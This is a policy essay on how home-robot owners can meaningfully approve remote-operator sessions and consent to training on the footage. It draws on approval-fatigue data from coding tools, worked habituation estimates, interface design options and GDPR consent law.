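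These figures are out of date because Android has long asked for the most sensitive permissions while the app is in use. Each app also listed its permissions only at installation, so the study can't show whether people pay less attention as requests are repeated.

Claude Code is a program that writes and runs software on the user's computer, and in its manual mode it asks before it runs a command. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approve 97 per cent of these requests. That alone doesn't prove carelessness, because most of the commands are probably safe and a careful user would approve most of them too.

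In a better test, a research vendor hired 1,053 testers for a coding study. Partway through each session, the text of one request changed to a clearly dangerous command, and the vendor recorded whether the tester approved it. Of the testers, 143 (13.6 per cent) refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more requests.

The decline is consistent with habituation, but testers who got through 50 requests may have been quick clickers from the start, and Anthropic doesn't report whether the moment of the change was random. More worryingly, five out of six testers approved the dangerous command before they had seen many requests, so repetition within the session can't be the whole explanation. They may have brought the habit with them, not understood the command, or not cared much about a test environment that wasn't their own computer. Anthropic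 also had an interest in the result, because it published the study to justify replacing most of these requests with an automatic check.

The same users reject 39 per cent of the plans Claude presents for approval. Many of those rejections are probably requests for a different approach and unrelated to danger. Still, people who approve nearly every individual command evidently do object when asked to approve the work as a whole.

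### From a screen to a living room

Neither study involved a robot, so their results can't be used to predict how many sessions owners would approve without reading the request. Owners have some advantages over the testers. "An operator will enter the bedroom" is easier to understand than a line of code, and the bedroom is their own. They may also get far fewer requests. Developers can face dozens or hundreds a day, while a household that books one session a week and approves each one again at the start gets about a hundred a year.

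Anyone who reads and understands a dangerous command can see that it is dangerous, but a laundry request may be worded the same as usual even when a child is ill at home.

A robot company could test whether owners read requests before approving them. With its customers' general agreement to such tests, it could occasionally send a request for the wrong room and connect nobody, whatever the owner answered. If 500 households each got one test a month, a fall in refusals like the one among Anthropic's testers would mean 85 refusals in an early month and 25 in a later one. Some owners would resent being deceived, but those who approved a false request might read the next one.

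### Three requests a day

As an illustration, suppose a robot needs help often enough that its owner gets three approval requests a day. The owner would refuse one request in 500 if they read them all properly, perhaps because it names the wrong room, but they properly read only 5 per cent.

- Requests: 3 × 365 = 1,095 a year
- Wrong requests: 1,095 ÷ 500 = 2.19 a year
- Wrong requests caught: 2.19 × 0.05 = 0.11 a year, or one in about nine years

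In those nine years, the owner also approves about 19 wrong requests. In a dispute over any of them, the company could show a record that the owner had agreed.

The 5 per cent is an assumption, although it happens to match the share of Anthropic's testers who refused after 50 or more requests. An owner who receives three requests a day passes 50 in 17 days. An owner who did as well as the testers' overall average would catch one wrong request in a little over three years.

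Reading every notice would take the owner only about four and a half hours a year, at some 15 seconds for a notice of about 60 words. But the owner would have to interrupt something else 1,095 times, and reading the notice would make no difference in 1,093 of those cases.

The obvious remedy is to ask less often. In an example where the owner gives standing approval for 90 per cent of sessions, about two requests a week remain, and the owner now reads half of them.

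| | Requests a year | Wrong ones among them | Share read | Time between catches |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A request for every session | 1,095 | 2.19 | 5% | About 9 years |
| Standing approvals, with wrong requests spread evenly | 110 | 0.22 | 50% | About 9 years |
| Standing approvals, with half the wrong requests among those that remain | 110 | 1.10 | 50% | Just under 2 years |

Standing approval leaves the owner with a tenth of the requests, and the owner reads ten times the share of them. If wrong requests are spread evenly, the owner catches exactly as many as before. Standing approval then spares the owner nearly a thousand interruptions a year but doesn't make the household any safer. The household becomes safer only if the remaining requests are the ones most likely to be wrong.

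### Choosing when to ask

A household that gives standing approval for a narrow chore can no longer refuse those sessions one by one. It must also resist widening the approval, which seems to be hard. By June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written standing rules for commands it could run without asking. Anthropic counts 5 per cent as allowing any command and another 43 per cent as having rules that are nearly as broad in practice. A home robot's app could avoid such broad approvals by not offering an "always allow operators" button.

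The robot could also ask for approval only when something has changed, such as when a session is longer than usual or in a different room. This limits requests to when they are most useful, but the software will miss some changes. To detect changes, the robot also has to keep a record of what is usual, including who tends to be at home and when, which a household may not want.

Gradual changes are a particular problem because no single session looks unusual. If each weekly session runs two minutes longer than the one before, the operator is staying 40 minutes longer after 20 weeks. The software should therefore compare each session with the one the owner originally approved.

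An expiry date limits how long a forgotten approval can cause harm, but it also creates more requests. Ten approvals that each last a month need 120 renewals a year, and owners will soon renew them as automatically as they approved the sessions. Approvals that nobody has used for a month could lapse. For the rest, a better compromise is probably three months for a kitchen and one month for anywhere more private.

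Sensitive rooms need a request that people can't approve by reflex. Instead of showing a "yes" button, the app could ask "Which room may the operator enter?" and list all the rooms with none selected. An owner who hasn't read the request has a good chance of picking the wrong room, in which case the session doesn't start. This takes a few seconds longer, and it works only if owners rarely see it. *For $20,000, a humanoid robot will do your household chores for you* (Merritt, 2025) lists cleaning the bathroom among the jobs for which NEO needs a 1X employee. A family that wants this done every day would get 365 special requests a year for the bathroom alone.

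Changing only how a request looks may not be enough to distinguish it from others. In an experiment by Portnoff and colleagues, a red symbol caught people's attention but did not reliably make them realise that the camera was recording.

A periodic review replaces many small decisions with a few larger ones. On Sunday evening, the app could show the coming week's sessions as a plan, with last week's sessions underneath. The high rejection rate for Claude's plans suggests that owners might engage with this more than with single requests, though a robot's weekly schedule may be duller than a plan for a piece of software. As with any approval given days ahead, the decision is less timely, and an owner who discovers a bad session afterwards can only prevent the next one. A review therefore works best with a check for changes just before the video opens. The list also has to be short, but three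 sessions a day would produce 21 entries a week, so the app should put the longest session and any in a new room at the top.

Repeated requests can also be a form of attack. Someone who has stolen a password can keep triggering login requests on the victim's phone until the victim taps "approve" to make them stop. Fake or overly persistent requests for robot sessions could wear an owner down in the same way. After a refusal, the system should not bring up that chore again for the rest of the day unless the owner does, even if a few owners who change their minds have to open the app themselves.

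### When refusing leaves the chore undone

All of this helps owners notice what they are approving, but it doesn't help those who dislike it and feel unable to say no. Merritt names vacuuming as another job that requires letting a 1X employee use the robot's body and cameras. If that is right, an owner who refuses every session can't use the $20,000 robot for vacuuming.

Subscribers who refuse operator sessions see what refusing costs them each time they pay the monthly fee. Lewis (2025) reports in *NEO the first 'consumer-ready humanoid robot' will do your chores* that the minimum term is six months, which comes to $2,994 at $499 a month. A subscriber who finds in the second month that they can't bear having operators in the home would have to keep paying for a robot that does only part of the housework, unless 1X's final terms allow early cancellation.

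Owners are under the most pressure to approve a remote operator when the robot is stuck halfway through a chore, so a company that wanted high approval rates could let the robot start first and request approval later. To avoid this, the robot could estimate before it starts whether it will need help and request approval then, although its estimates will often be wrong.

Companies can make it easier for owners to refuse. The app could offer a later time on the same screen as "no", or let the robot finish the parts of the chore it can do alone. A trial month with a full refund would help people who can't know how they will feel about operators until one has run the robot in their home. The company would lose some operator time and have some robots returned. These measures don't help much when the owner can't do the chore without the robot, as with the owner in a wheelchair who needs a drink.

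High approval rates are hard to interpret for the same reason. If owners approved 97 per cent of sessions, they may have been content, not been reading the requests, or seen no alternative. Asking a sample of them afterwards what they had agreed to, and whether they would have refused if the chore could have waited, would help to distinguish these explanations.

### One yes for the chore and the training

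An owner who approves an Expert session also contributes training data by default, which Jang and colleagues present as "helping NEO learn while getting the job done". Android's permission lists had a similar flaw, since a user who objected to one permission had to accept it or go without the app. NEO's owner, though, can opt out of the training.

Børnich bases the "social contract" on a claim that Lewis quotes from the Wall Street Journal: "If we don't have your data, we can't make the product better." TechRadar's Lance Ulanoff broadly agrees. He thinks humanoid robots will never become practical without plenty of data from users' homes, but he wants limits on its use.

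Børnich's claim is too strong, though, when applied to any one buyer. With 10,000 robots in use, one owner who opts out removes about 0.01 per cent of the data. 1X also has other sources. According to SMARTmania, the company's World Model draws on an enormous number of internet videos, and employees were first in line to try the early production robots in their own homes. The claim is more plausible if most customers opt out, so 1X has a reason to want them to share their data.

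Buyers also can't be sure that sharing footage will get them a more autonomous robot. In October 2025, Daring Fireball doubted that 1X would ever achieve a practical degree of autonomy with NEO, and called the arrangement a scam. The World Model demonstrations have since given some reason to be less pessimistic, but they come from the company itself. An owner who shares a year of footage is betting that the software will improve while they still own the robot.

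1X's assurance to people who don't want to share data is softer than Børnich's remark, but it is unclear how much 1X promised. SMARTmania, paraphrasing in Czech, reports a promise that the robot also works without data sharing. AiNews quotes the English answer about opting out at some length, and the quoted text doesn't include that promise.

AiNews writes that most of NEO's features function even when it is disconnected, but those can't include Expert sessions. None of these accounts settles whether an owner who opts out can still book an Expert on the same terms as everyone else. If they can, they lose nothing by refusing, but if opting out also ends Expert sessions, they lose help with the chores the robot can't do alone. BGR adds that the opt-out covers "certain" data collection and sharing from the live video, so some may continue regardless.

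How easy the opt-out is to find will also matter. *Good Luck Opting Out* (2026), a report by the American privacy organisation EPIC, criticises companies for preselecting checkboxes, hiding important information about opting out, and making people log in or pay for a subscription first. An opt-out inside NEO's app would require at least a login, which only the owner is sure to have.

### What European law asks of a yes

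Under the GDPR, consent must be freely given, specific, informed and unambiguous, and the person must give it through a statement or a clear action. In the Planet49 case (2019), the EU's Court of Justice ruled that a pre-ticked box doesn't count as consent. A rule that lets 1X train on footage until the owner objects would therefore not count as consent in Europe. The company could ask owners to opt in, or it could rely on the legal ground of legitimate interests, which suits an opt-out better but would be hard to establish for video from inside a home.

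Børnich's social contract would have trouble meeting the GDPR's requirement that consent be specific. Buying a robot is a single act, so the buyer can't use it to decide separately whether to let an operator in, allow the recording to be kept, and allow it to be used for training. Under the GDPR's recitals, which explain how to read its rules, consent is presumed not to be free if people can't agree separately to different uses where separate agreement would be appropriate.

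Whether consent is "freely given" also depends on what happens to people who refuse. The law gives great weight to whether a company makes a contract conditional on consent to data use that the contract doesn't require. An operator has to see the laundry to fold it, but 1X doesn't have to train future software on the video to get the laundry folded. The European Data Protection Board, which brings together the national regulators, has taken the view that improving a service is generally not necessary for performing the contract. That would weaken any argument by 1X that customers are paying for a robot that improves. So if 1X relied on consent and reserved Expert sessions for owners who shared their data, that consent would be open to serious challenge. If NEO really does work as well without sharing, 1X is in a much stronger position.

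Kathleen McGee, the lawyer TechRadar interviewed, advises AI developers to follow the strictest privacy law that applies anywhere. For 1X, that would mean asking American owners to opt in too. The company would probably get less footage, since many people never change a default setting.

Specific consent can make habituation worse. If the app asked about viewing, keeping and training before each of three daily sessions, the owner would face 3,285 questions a year instead of 1,095, and would read even fewer of them. It makes more sense to ask about training once, on a separate screen with no answer preselected, and again only if the company wants to use the footage for something new.

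An owner who has agreed to let their recordings be used for training may still want to exclude one session, such as one in which their daughter walked through in a towel. The GDPR requires that withdrawing consent be as easy as giving it, but withdrawal doesn't make earlier training unlawful, and the company can hardly remove one recording from a finished model. 1X could hold each recording for two weeks before using it and put a "don't use this one" button next to the session in the weekly review. The owner could then decide after seeing what the operator saw, without having to answer another question before the robot does the laundry.
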